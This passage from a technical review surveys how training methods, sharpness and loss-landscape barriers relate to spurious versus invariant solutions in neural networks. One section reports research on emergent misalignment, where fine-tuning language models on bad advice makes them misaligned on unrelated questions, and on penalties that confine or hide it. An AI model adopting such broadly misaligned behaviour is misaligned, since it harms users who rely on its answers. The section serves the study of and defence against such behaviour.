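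Their benchmark, H-CMNIST, tests both parts. Each class has its own digit shape and colour, so both features are invariant. The spurious feature is the position of a white box, which matches the class in 95% of the training images and is reversed in the test images. Some test images also lack the colour cue. ASAM is a version of SAM that adjusts for the scale of the weights. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

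| | Shape and colour, box reversed | Shape only, box reversed | Shape only, no box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.1 | 34.6 | 57.4 |
| ASAM | 98.6 | 34.8 | 57.1 |
| Group DRO | 99.9 | 57.5 | 61.4 |
| ASGDRO | 99.9 | 66.6 | 69.2 |

Without colour, ASAM relies on the box as much as ERM does. ASGDRO does better than group DRO, although its results vary by about 6 points between runs. The pattern is similar for worst-group accuracy on standard datasets. (CivilComments is a collection of online comments to classify as toxic or not.)

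| | ColoredMNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0 | 63.7 | 47.8 | 56.0 |
| ASAM | 34.1 | 72.4 | 46.5 | 58.9 |
| Group DRO | 68.6 | 90.6 | 87.2 | 70.0 |
| ASGDRO | 74.2 | 91.4 | 91.0 | 71.8 |

Group labels account for most of the improvement, and flatness adds between 0.8 and 5.6 points. These figures are only roughly comparable, because Kim and colleagues took the ERM and group DRO results from another paper. On DomainBed, ASGDRO averaged 65.9%, one point below SWAD, which does not use a worst-group objective.

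### Sharpness can change while the function stays the same

A network that multiplies its input by two weights, u and then v, gives the same outputs with weights (1, 1) as with (10, 0.1). If the best product is 1, both settings minimize the loss. With squared loss and an input of average squared size 1, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue at these minima is proportional to u² + v², which is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second. The same rescaling works between the layers of many real networks, so one can make almost any solution look sharp.

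Adaptive sharpness solves this problem by measuring each change relative to the size of the weight it changes. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested whether this measure predicts accuracy. They ranked networks by sharpness and by test error, then computed the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they agree and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

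- **ImageNet.** For 56 image networks trained from scratch, the correlation was close to zero or negative, both on ordinary test images and on shifted ones such as sketches.
- **CLIP.** For 72 versions of CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images, flatter solutions had consistently higher error on the shifted images.
- **BERT.** For 50 BERT models trained on MultiNLI, the correlation never exceeded 0.04.

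The BERT test comes closest to comparing spurious and invariant solutions. Its 50 models differed only in their random seed and were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. HANS, the shifted test set, tests whether a model assumes that one sentence follows from another whenever the two share the same words. On one part of HANS, the models' error ranged from about 45% to 95%, but sharpness did not identify which models relied on this shortcut.

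The learning rate is a plausible explanation for the CLIP result. Larger learning rates usually lead to flatter minima. When CLIP is fine-tuned on ImageNet, a large learning rate also damages pretrained features that were more robust than any the model could learn from the new data, so the flattest models are also the most damaged.

Even in a simple model, the right sharpness measure depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed a linear predictor in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is a good guide when only a few inputs matter. Worst-case sharpness equals the largest coefficient, which is a better guide when many inputs matter equally. A developer who doesn't know which features are spurious has no obvious way to choose between the two measures.

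### Why a spurious feature can give a flat minimum

A linear classifier with one feature shows why flatness carries so little information about which feature a model uses. Let the feature have value x, the weight be w, and the output be z = wx. With logistic loss, the curvature with respect to w is x²p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct label. Adaptive sharpness multiplies this by w², which gives

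$$z^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

The expression depends only on the size of the output, whichever feature the classifier uses. It is 0.17 at z = 5 and 0.0045 at z = 10, so a colour-based classifier with outputs of 10 is about 37 times as flat as a shape-based one with outputs of 5. Networks often learn simple features such as colour first, which gives the outputs based on them the most time to grow.

Colour predicts the wrong label for some training examples, and these can make a colour-based solution sharp if the network barely fits them. But once a large network has memorised them with confidence, the curvature they add disappears too. Andriushchenko and colleagues also removed this effect of confidence by rescaling the outputs to a standard size, but sharpness still did not reliably predict error.

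Optimisation theorists call a minimum spurious if it is local but not global. *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models* (2020) proves that, for one family of shallow networks, the Hessian's eigenvalues at some of these minima become almost the same as at the global minima as the network grows, so curvature alone cannot separate them.

### Do large learning rates help because they find flat minima?

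In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate when training on synthetic, semi-synthetic and real images. In most experiments, they kept the rate constant within each run, used no ℓ2 penalty, and trained until the network fit every training example. In the main artificial datasets, the spurious feature did not match the label in 2.5% or 10% of training examples. They tested on data where the feature and label were unrelated, except on CelebA, where they measured worst-group accuracy.

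| Dataset and network | Learning rates tried | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Two digits, the brighter one spurious, ResNet-50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Photograph with a spurious digit, ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA, pretrained Swin Transformer | 0.0000001 to 0.0001 | 40.9% | 48.2% |

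Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. The ranges are large, given that nothing else about the training changed. But in the artificial datasets the invariant feature always indicates the correct label, so these results do not cover the original ColoredMNIST, where a quarter of the labels are wrong.

In the proposed mechanism, a network first learns the spurious feature, so it gets most examples right and the conflicting ones wrong. A large learning rate makes its outputs grow quickly, which makes those mistakes very confident. As the outputs grow, the logistic loss on the mistakes keeps rising, while the loss on correct answers shrinks towards zero.

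For instance, in a batch of 97 ordinary and 3 conflicting examples, the conflicting ones account for 11% of the loss when the outputs have size 1 and 96% when they have size 5. The next updates mostly push the network away from the spurious feature. With a small learning rate, the network can instead keep that feature and gradually memorise the conflicting examples.

In several of their experiments, test accuracy correlated strongly with the largest share of a batch's loss that came from conflicting examples. This supports the mechanism but doesn't prove it. Their proposition covers only this share of the loss, and only for a network that already follows the spurious rule. They also say they don't have a complete explanation.

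The evidence for flatness is weaker. Barsbey and colleagues report only initial evidence that wide minima accompany greater use of the invariant feature. They also tuned ASAM, which seeks flat minima directly. With a ResNet-18, ASAM's best accuracy was within about a point of the best learning rate's on both digit datasets. On photographs with a spurious digit, however, ASAM reached only 34.1%, compared with 47.5% for the best learning rate.

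SAM may also help through a similar reweighting. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) find that SAM's uphill step evens out the influence of different examples and slows the learning of features the network already knows well, which helps it learn harder ones. They trained a simple classifier on each network's internal representation to recover the feature that ordinary training had learned less well. On CelebA, the classifier's error was 20.9% with ordinary training and 15.1% with SAM.

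On Waterbirds, however, the background was the harder feature by this test, and SAM lowered the error for both bird and background. A richer representation makes it easier to retrain the final layer to use the right feature, but SAM alone does not make the model use it.

### Which measure separates the two kinds of solution?

Kim, Lim and Song (2022) made the most direct measurement in an earlier version of the ASGDRO paper. They computed the Hessian's largest eigenvalue on Waterbirds separately for the majority groups, where bird and background match, and the minority groups, where they don't.

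| | Majority groups | Minority groups | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 990 | 4,894 | 2,265 |
| ASAM | 972 | 5,475 | 2,624 |
| Group DRO | 131 | 447 | 353 |
| ASGDRO | 107 | 342 | 279 |

The two methods that rely more on the background have far sharper solutions, especially for the minority groups. But ASAM has slightly higher eigenvalues than ERM and still has better worst-group accuracy, so this measure of sharpness does not rank even these four methods correctly. Rescaling the weights can also change the measure, because it is the plain Hessian eigenvalue.

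The figures may not describe the training loss either. Minority groups make up about 5% of the Waterbirds training set, and the largest eigenvalue for all examples cannot exceed the average of the group values weighted by group size. For ERM, that average would be about 1,200, but the reported value is 2,265. The measurement may have used small batches or a different mix of examples. If it used held-out images, the minority values could be high partly because ERM misclassifies many minority images.

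Curvature measured group by group is therefore the best candidate for distinguishing spurious minima from invariant ones, when networks are trained from similar starting points on data with known groups. But anyone with group labels can measure worst-group accuracy directly, which is easier to compute and interpret. Without group labels, neither the Hessian's largest eigenvalue nor adaptive sharpness on the pooled training data reliably separates the two.

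## Are spurious and invariant solutions separated in the loss landscape?

When two networks rely on different features, the loss is often high on the straight line between their weights. A curved path of low loss usually connects them, so they are only partly separated. The loss surfaces of individual environments can also differ around a solution, and this difference isn't visible in the average loss.

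### Minima that exist only in the pooled data

*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a two-parameter model trained on two observations, A and B. The average loss is zero at (−0.5, −0.5) and at (0.8, 0.8), and gradient descent reaches one or the other depending on where it starts. When the model is trained on A or B alone from the same starting points, gradient descent can still reach the first minimum but never the second. Near the second minimum, the gradients from A and B are at right angles, so only their combination leads there.

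They compare this to learning from two second-hand chess puzzle books. One has arrows marking the right moves, and the other has handwritten solutions. A student can solve every puzzle in both by following the arrows or reading the solutions, without learning chess.

Their inconsistency score measures how far the environments disagree around a solution θ\*. Let $N_e$ be the connected region around θ\* where the loss in environment e stays within ε of its value at θ\*. The score is

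$$\mathcal I^{\varepsilon}(\theta^*)=\max_{e,e'}\ \max_{\theta\in N_e}\big|R_{e'}(\theta)-R_e(\theta)\big|$$

Suppose the loss is ½(0.05x² + y²) in one environment and ½(x² + 0.05y²) in the other. Moving along x until the first loss reaches ε raises the second to 20ε, so the score is 19ε. If the loss were ½(0.525x² + 0.525y²) in both environments, the score would be zero. The average loss, and therefore its sharpness, is the same in both cases.

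### Keeping only the gradients that agree

Parascandolo and colleagues turn this idea into a training rule, the AND-mask. At each step, it computes a separate gradient for each of the m environments and keeps the average gradient for parameter j only if

$$\Big|\sum_{e=1}^m \operatorname{sign}\big(\partial R_e/\partial\theta_j\big)\Big|\ \ge\ \tau m$$

A parameter moves only if its gradient has the same sign in enough environments, with the threshold set by τ. With 32 environments, τ = 0.5 requires at least 24 matching signs, and τ = 1 requires all 32. If the signs were random, all 32 would match about once in two billion tries. With only two environments, random signs match half the time, so the rule filters out much less noise.

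The main test was a synthetic task with 32 environments of 1,280 examples each. Two input dimensions formed interlocking spirals, which always indicated the label but were hard to learn. Another 32 dimensions contained a simple shortcut that differed between environments and was random in the test data. Only the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy. IRM did not, and standard regularisers did no better than chance.

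The rule can also work without environment labels. Parascandolo and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels, treating each image as its own environment. With ordinary training, the network memorised the labels, but the mask prevented this even at a low threshold. With the correct labels, the mask did not noticeably reduce test accuracy. They also trained a network on 64 levels of the video game CoinRun to imitate an expert player, then tested it on 2,000 levels. The ten best runs with the mask had lower test loss than the ten best without it. They still say the mask is unlikely to be practical for every application.

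### When every environment rewards the spurious feature

The AND-mask would not solve the original ColoredMNIST task. In the two-bit version, colour predicts the label in both training environments, so both gradients push the model towards using it. At the invariant predictor, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the colour weight are −0.60 and −0.45. Both have the same sign, so masked training moves away from the invariant solution.

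Starting from zero, masked gradient descent with small steps stops at weights of about 0.30 on shape and 0.51 on colour, compared with 0.29 and 0.60 for the ERM predictor. When colour is reversed, the masked solution has a loss of about 0.87, while ERM has 0.985 and the invariant predictor has 0.375. The mask suits tasks like the spirals, where the invariant feature can fit every environment perfectly and the shortcuts conflict.

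Masked training stops there because each gradient has opposite signs in the two environments. *SAND-mask* (2021) calls such regions dead zones and proposes a smoother mask to avoid them. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) applies a continuous mask when fine-tuning language models. Its mask shrinks conflicting gradients exponentially but never to zero, so training can settle only where the average gradient is zero. In the two-bit task, the only such point is the ERM predictor.

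### What does a barrier between two networks mean?

Mode connectivity is the existence of a low-loss path between two trained networks. In linear mode connectivity, the path is a straight line, which one follows by gradually blending the weights of one network into those of the other. The height of the barrier on that line is

$$B(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\max_{0\le t\le1}\Big[L\big((1-t)\theta_1+t\theta_2\big)-(1-t)L(\theta_1)-tL(\theta_2)\Big]$$

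A barrier does not prove that two networks use different features. In the earlier network, which multiplies its input by two weights, the weight pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical outputs. Halfway between them, the weights are (5.5, 0.55), whose product is about 3 instead of 1, so the loss is high. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, for some networks, barriers of this kind can be arbitrarily high.

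Reordering a network's neurons can also create a barrier without changing its outputs, so researchers often align the neurons of two networks before measuring the barrier between them. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, have symmetries beyond neuron reordering, and that accounting for them can reduce or remove barriers.

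The absence of a barrier also doesn't prove that two networks use the same feature. If shape and colour both match the label perfectly in training, a linear model can use either one, and every weighted average of the two solutions also has zero loss. In the linear-regression example with coexisting minima, the penalty alone separated them.

### Fine-tuned text classifiers fall into groups

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared 100 BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI. All started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting values of the final layer. For each pair, the researchers evaluated blends of the two models' weights, in steps of one tenth, on 512 examples. They then grouped the models by the convexity gap, the highest barrier on any part of the line between two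 models.

This gave two groups, of 88 and 12 models. The table shows mean accuracy on ordinary MNLI validation data and on the HANS examples where the shared-words shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS, shared words | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The two groups are almost equally accurate on ordinary data, but the smaller group relies on the shared-words shortcut much more often. Even the larger group misclassifies most examples where that shortcut fails. The larger group also tends to do worse than the smaller one on another part of HANS, which tests for the shortcut of treating a sentence as implying any complete phrase inside it. The barrier therefore separates two kinds of shortcut solution rather than spurious solutions from invariant ones.

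Training longer did not reliably move models between groups. On Quora question pairs, a duplicate-detection task, some models near the boundary drifted towards the larger group, while those near the centre of either group became more firmly part of it. Convexity gaps measured on the MNLI training data also predicted HANS accuracy, so the groups can be found without shifted test data.

The pattern does not always hold. Juneja and colleagues found no clear groups among models fine-tuned from RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining, although the barriers were about as high as between BERT models. Among 48 models trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, all the substantial barriers involved a single outlier, which did better than the rest on sentences from new sources. On MNLI, the plain distance between two models' weights predicted their behaviour about as well as the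 convexity gap, so the barriers themselves may not matter.

### Networks that rely on different cues

Lubana and colleagues controlled the features directly by adding a small box, whose position indicated the class, to CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks with and without the box. Networks trained with the box relied on it, while the others ignored it. Both kinds had low loss on images with the box, but the straight line between their weights crossed a loss barrier, even after their neurons were aligned.

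A curved path did connect them:

$$\gamma(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_1+2t(1-t)\theta_{12}+t^2\theta_2$$

Here $\theta_{12}$ is a third set of weights, trained so that the loss stays low along the whole curve. The loss is low only on the kind of data used to find the curve. Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically connected if the loss along the curve also stays low when each input attribute is randomised in turn. The networks in this experiment were not mechanistically connected, because randomising the box's position sharply lowered accuracy near the network that relied on it.

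They conjecture that if a barrier remains after accounting for symmetries, the two networks must rely on different features. Their theorem for networks with one hidden layer instead shows that networks relying on features of different complexity must have a barrier between them. It does not rule out barriers between networks that use the same feature.

### Fine-tuning across a barrier

Lubana and colleagues also took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on images without it. With small or medium learning rates, the networks usually stayed linearly connected to their starting points and kept relying on the box. Large learning rates produced a barrier and ended the reliance on the box, but they reduced ordinary accuracy when clean images were scarce.

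Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) creates the barrier deliberately. It adds two terms to the ordinary loss on clean images:

- The barrier term picks a random point on the line back to the original network and pushes the loss there, on images with the box, towards 1.
- The invariance term pulls together each class's average internal representation with and without the box.

The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 80% of the original training images had the box. Each method then used 2,500 clean images. A network that ignores the box should score about the same in the first three columns and 10%, the accuracy of random guessing, in the last.

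| | No box | Box in usual position | Box in random position | Box kept, photograph replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 69.9 | 98.4 | 15.7 | 90.9 |
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| Retraining the last layer | 65.1 | 81.8 | 27.0 | 53.2 |
| CBFT | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.7 |
| CBFT without the barrier term | 71.6 | 89.9 | 66.3 | 23.5 |
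| CBFT without the invariance term | 69.3 | 64.8 | 68.1 | 9.7 |

Fine-tuning and CBFT have nearly the same accuracy on images without the box, so testing only on clean images would not reveal the difference between them. Training from scratch on the 2,500 clean images also avoids relying on the box but reaches only 47.5% accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, most of the gain comes from the barrier term. The barrier term alone is not enough on Dominoes, a dataset that joins each photograph to a picture of clothing as the cue. With 80% cue data and no invariance term, accuracy was 71.3% without the cue but 20.1% with it. The network had learned to treat the cue as evidence against the correct class, which also creates a barrier.

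CBFT can fail too. On CIFAR-100 with the cue in 90% of the original images, a model fine-tuned with CBFT still predicted the cue's class 46.0% of the time after the photograph was replaced, compared with 1% for random guessing. CBFT also requires clean images, so the developer must already know which cue to remove.

### Why doesn't training follow the curved paths?

Lubana and colleagues prove that if a network is wide enough, a continuous path of zero loss connects any two zero-loss solutions, even if the solutions use different features. For some smooth activation functions, one more neuron per layer than the minimum needed to fit the data is enough. Narrower networks can have separate zero-loss regions, and *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that different optimisers can reach different regions.

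Juneja and colleagues found curves connecting models from their two groups, along which MNLI loss stayed nearly constant but HANS loss peaked partway. Models along a path of low training loss can therefore behave differently on shifted data.

Training may also be unlikely to follow such a path. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) measured the curvature along low-loss paths between image networks trained on CIFAR-10. The loss was often lower in the middle of a path than at its ends, but the curvature was much higher.

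Their simplified model has a loss of ½g(y)x², where y is the position along the path and g(y) is the curvature across it. The lowest loss is zero at every y. Random noise in training keeps pushing x away from zero, and this costs more where the valley is narrow. On average, the noise acts like an extra loss of

$$T\ln g(y)$$

where T is the noise level, roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If the curvature rises tenfold towards the middle of the path, the noise creates an effective barrier of about 2.3T, even though the loss itself has none.

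Di Carlo and colleagues tested this by starting networks partway along a path and constraining them to it during training. The networks drifted to the nearer end, even where the loss rose slightly on the way. Smaller batches and larger learning rates made the drift faster. Without the constraint, training left the path. All the networks were trained on the same ordinary photographs, so the experiment does not show whether the same effect separates spurious solutions from invariant ones.

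### Bad global minima and ordinary regularisation

Even without a known barrier, gradient descent can stay near a poor starting point. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) copied each training image several times, blanked out some pixels in the copies and gave them random labels. They trained a network to memorise these labels, then continued training it on the original images with their correct labels. The table shows test accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

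| Training on the correct labels | Random start | Start from memorised random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With ℓ2 penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With altered copies of images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Every version fit essentially all the training images, so the differences come from which solution training reached. On CIFAR-100, the poor start cost plain gradient descent up to 40 points. Any two of the three additions removed nearly all the damage on CIFAR-10. (Momentum carries part of each update over to the next, so it is a change to the optimiser rather than a regulariser.)

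These solutions are not spurious minima in the sense used here, because the network memorised noise instead of learning a feature that predicts the label. But they show that the effect of regularisation can depend on where training starts. The ℓ2 penalty added less than 3 points from a random start and 27 from the poor start.

Liu and colleagues suggest that regularisation changes the loss surface far from any good solution, making poor starting points easier to leave. Plain gradient descent moved the weights by about 0.2 times the size of the final weights, compared with about 12 times with all three additions. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the ℓ2 penalty shrinks the final weights, which makes the same movement look larger. Liu and colleagues did not measure the loss between the good and bad solutions, so it is unclear whether plain gradient descent was stuck behind a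 barrier or simply found a nearby solution that fit the data.

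## What happens in language models when a penalty is removed?

In the clearest case so far, a language model started at the wanted solution but returned to the unwanted one when it was trained without the penalty. The case involves emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on harmful answers in one subject makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

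### Confining the behaviour to medicine

Turner, Soligo and colleagues tried to train a model that gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves normally. Mixing good advice on other subjects into the training data did not produce one. When bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data, the model still became generally misaligned. At a ratio of 1 to 12, this misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

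Adding a penalty did work. The objective was

$$J_\lambda(\theta)=L_{\text{medical}}(\theta)+\lambda\,D_{\text{other}}(\theta,\theta_0)$$

The first term is the usual loss on the bad medical advice. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model θ₀. This term was computed only on other subjects, such as finance, using examples of both good and bad advice. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

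When the penalty was removed and training continued on the medical data, the model became generally misaligned again, both with a steering vector (a single trained vector added to the model's internal activations) and with LoRA adapters (small trainable matrices added to frozen weights). In the opposite experiment, a generally misaligned model eventually learned the narrow solution after the penalty was added.

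In these experiments, the penalty determined where training ended up, regardless of which solution it started from. In the linear-regression example, by contrast, gradient descent could get stuck in either minimum. The cause of the drift back to colour on ColoredMNIST was unclear. The reversion here is easier to interpret because λ was zero and the general solution had the lower training loss.

### Loss, size and stability of the two solutions

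Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared the solutions by multiplying the fine-tuned parameters by a range of factors and measuring the loss on the medical data at each one. Even at the scale that minimized its loss, the narrow solution had a higher loss than the general one. At that scale, it also usually had a larger parameter norm (the overall size of the change to the model). An ℓ2 penalty on that change would therefore usually increase the general solution's advantage.

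For stability, they replaced the fine-tuned parameters x with

$$x'=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x+\varepsilon\,y$$

where y is noise at right angles to x. At every noise level ε, the training loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one. These comparisons used adapters in a single middle layer, but Turner and Soligo report similar results with adapters in every layer.

It is less clear why the general solution fits medical data better, since both solutions can give bad medical advice. One of the researchers suggested that the narrow solution has to classify questions as medical or non-medical, and that occasional mistakes greatly increase the loss. Suppose the general model gives every target answer a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. A narrow model might give 0.6 to nine answers in ten but only 0.01 to the tenth, because it misclassifies the question as non-medical.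 Its average probability is higher, at 0.54, but so is its average loss, at 0.92.

A reader objected that models recognise medical questions easily and could treat doubtful ones as medical. Another replied that even slight doubt lowers the probability of the target answer, which raises the loss. Nobody in the discussion had tested this directly.

### How the comparison with ColoredMNIST works

Without the penalty, training tends to find the general solution, just as it tends to find the colour-based solution on ColoredMNIST. A colour-based classifier uses a feature it should ignore, whereas a generally misaligned model fails to take the subject of the question into account. Every training question is medical, so making the model's behaviour depend on the subject would do little to reduce the training loss.

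Unlike IRMv1 and V-REx, which use only the training environments, the KL penalty directly limits behaviour outside the training domain. The developer therefore needs examples from other domains and a reference model that behaves acceptably on them. The equivalent on ColoredMNIST would be images with reversed colours and a trusted model's predictions for them.

A misalignment rate of zero also doesn't show that λ is large enough. With a lower λ, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but became generally misaligned when Turner, Soligo and colleagues scaled up the fine-tuned parameters. These models had still learned the general solution, but too weakly for it to show in their answers. With a higher λ, scaling up the parameters did not make the models generally misaligned.

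### Does unpenalised training always find the general solution?

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a better solution without using a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. Across 29 schedules, they found no run with both clearly better general behaviour and a similar or lower training loss. They note that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that are all generally misaligned.

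The effect is not universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned consistently across random seeds. But Turner, Soligo and colleagues had earlier produced the effect in models with only 0.5 billion parameters, using other harmful datasets. The choice of data probably explains much of the difference, since code also had a much weaker effect than advice in the 7-billion-parameter model discussed below.

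Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment appeared late in training. In the seven runs where it occurred, the model had already learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. Early stopping could therefore replace the penalty in some cases, but it may hide the problem, as a weak penalty does. One early-stopped model behaved much like the fully trained version under adversarial prompts.

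The evidence on the loss landscape is incomplete. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* found loss barriers between text classifiers that use different shortcuts. By contrast, *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* (2025) reports linear connections between models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets. It compares only generally misaligned models, so it does not show whether a barrier separates the general solution from the narrow one.

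Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured curvature at the original 14-billion-parameter model along the weight directions that fine-tuning on harmful advice uses. None of the directions was flat, and their total curvature was about seven times that of a matched random set. This counts against the idea that models become misaligned by moving along a flat direction. It does not contradict the stability result, which concerns random noise around a model that has already been fine-tuned.

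Nadaf also removed a related set of directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. The rate of general misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also no longer learned the harmful behaviour in the training domain, so the intervention prevented misalignment altogether rather than confining it to that domain.

### It matters where the penalty is measured

A company that offers fine-tuning to customers may not know which other domains to protect. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) therefore computed the KL penalty on the customer's training data itself, with λ = 0.1. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, with each percentage based on a single run.

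| Harmful training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Training domain, no penalty | Training domain, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty reduces general misalignment by about 90%, but it also suppresses what the model learns from the customer's data. This may be welcome when the data is harmful, but it can also happen when the data is harmless. In one test, the model had to learn algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions, while fine-tuning with the penalty reached 0 to 1%. The penalty does not block all new learning, however. On questions in Faroese, it raised accuracy from 41.6% to 44.6%.

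Adding selected safe examples, equal to 5% of the training data, worked better. On the medical data, general misalignment fell to 1.5%, but the model still gave bad medical advice 52.4% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result that mixing in five good examples for every bad one was not enough. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) traces much of the disagreement in the literature to the test, because longer test prompts substantially change the measured rate. Misalignment rates from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

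### Invariance penalties on text

Invariance penalties have a mixed record on language tasks. The most detailed recent test comes from Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, who used IRMv1 to classify book reviews by helpfulness, news articles by topic and film descriptions by genre. They built two training environments and a reversed test environment for each of three kinds of shortcut:

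- **Label-generated.** They inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout the text. It matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never in the test. They also flipped 20% of the training labels.
- **Confounding.** A hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word matched the hidden variable 99% and 90% of the time in training, and never in the test.
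- **Selection bias.** They chose examples so that an existing property, such as length, fitted a pattern 70% and 90% of the time in training. The film data, for instance, had mostly long romance descriptions and short thriller ones. The test contained only exceptions.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, for ERM and then for IRMv1 at λ = 100.

| Shortcut | Book reviews | News | Film descriptions |
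|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection bias | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRMv1 does better in all nine cases, but scores 2 to 12 points lower on data that resembles the training set. The result for confounding is the least certain, because ERM beat every IRMv1 setting there in the preliminary search for λ, across all three datasets and all four levels of label noise. The paper nevertheless describes IRMv1 as consistently better.

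Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRMv1 under favourable conditions. They chose λ by accuracy on reversed data, and they trained only a linear classifier on top of DistilBERT, a small language model whose weights stayed fixed. Such a classifier has at most a few thousand weights, far too few to memorise 70,000 or more training texts, so the results do not show what would happen if the whole language model were trainable.

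The best λ depended on how reliable the labels were. The next table shows test accuracy from the same search on news articles with the label-generated shortcut.

| Training labels flipped | ERM | λ = 50 | λ = 75 | λ = 100 | λ = 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 79.8 | 80.9 | 73.3 | 67.7 |
| 25% | 30.9 | 76.6 | 78.4 | 80.5 | 80.3 |

When the labels are clean, the article's content predicts them better than the inserted word does, so ERM already does well and a strong penalty only removes useful signal. Label noise makes the inserted word the better predictor in training, and the strong penalty then does more good than harm.

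### Shortcuts that IRM did not fully remove

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in short biographies. The person's gender matched the profession's usual gender 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and never in the test. Across ten pairs of professions, IRMv1 at λ = 1,000 raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. But for attorneys and paralegals, accuracy reached only 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing.

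Actors' names in film reviews were harder to deal with. In 5% of the training reviews, the researchers replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman, mostly in positive reviews, or Adam Sandler, mostly in negative ones. The name matched the review's sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. They then tested three versions of each review, one unchanged, one with the matching name and one with the misleading name. The last two columns show by how many points the misleading name lowered accuracy.

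| λ | Overall accuracy | Cost of "Freeman" in negative reviews | Cost of "Sandler" in positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 73.9 | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| 10 | 74.5 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| 25 | 74.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 73.2 | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| 75 | 72.6 | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 70.4 | 14.8 | −5.1 |

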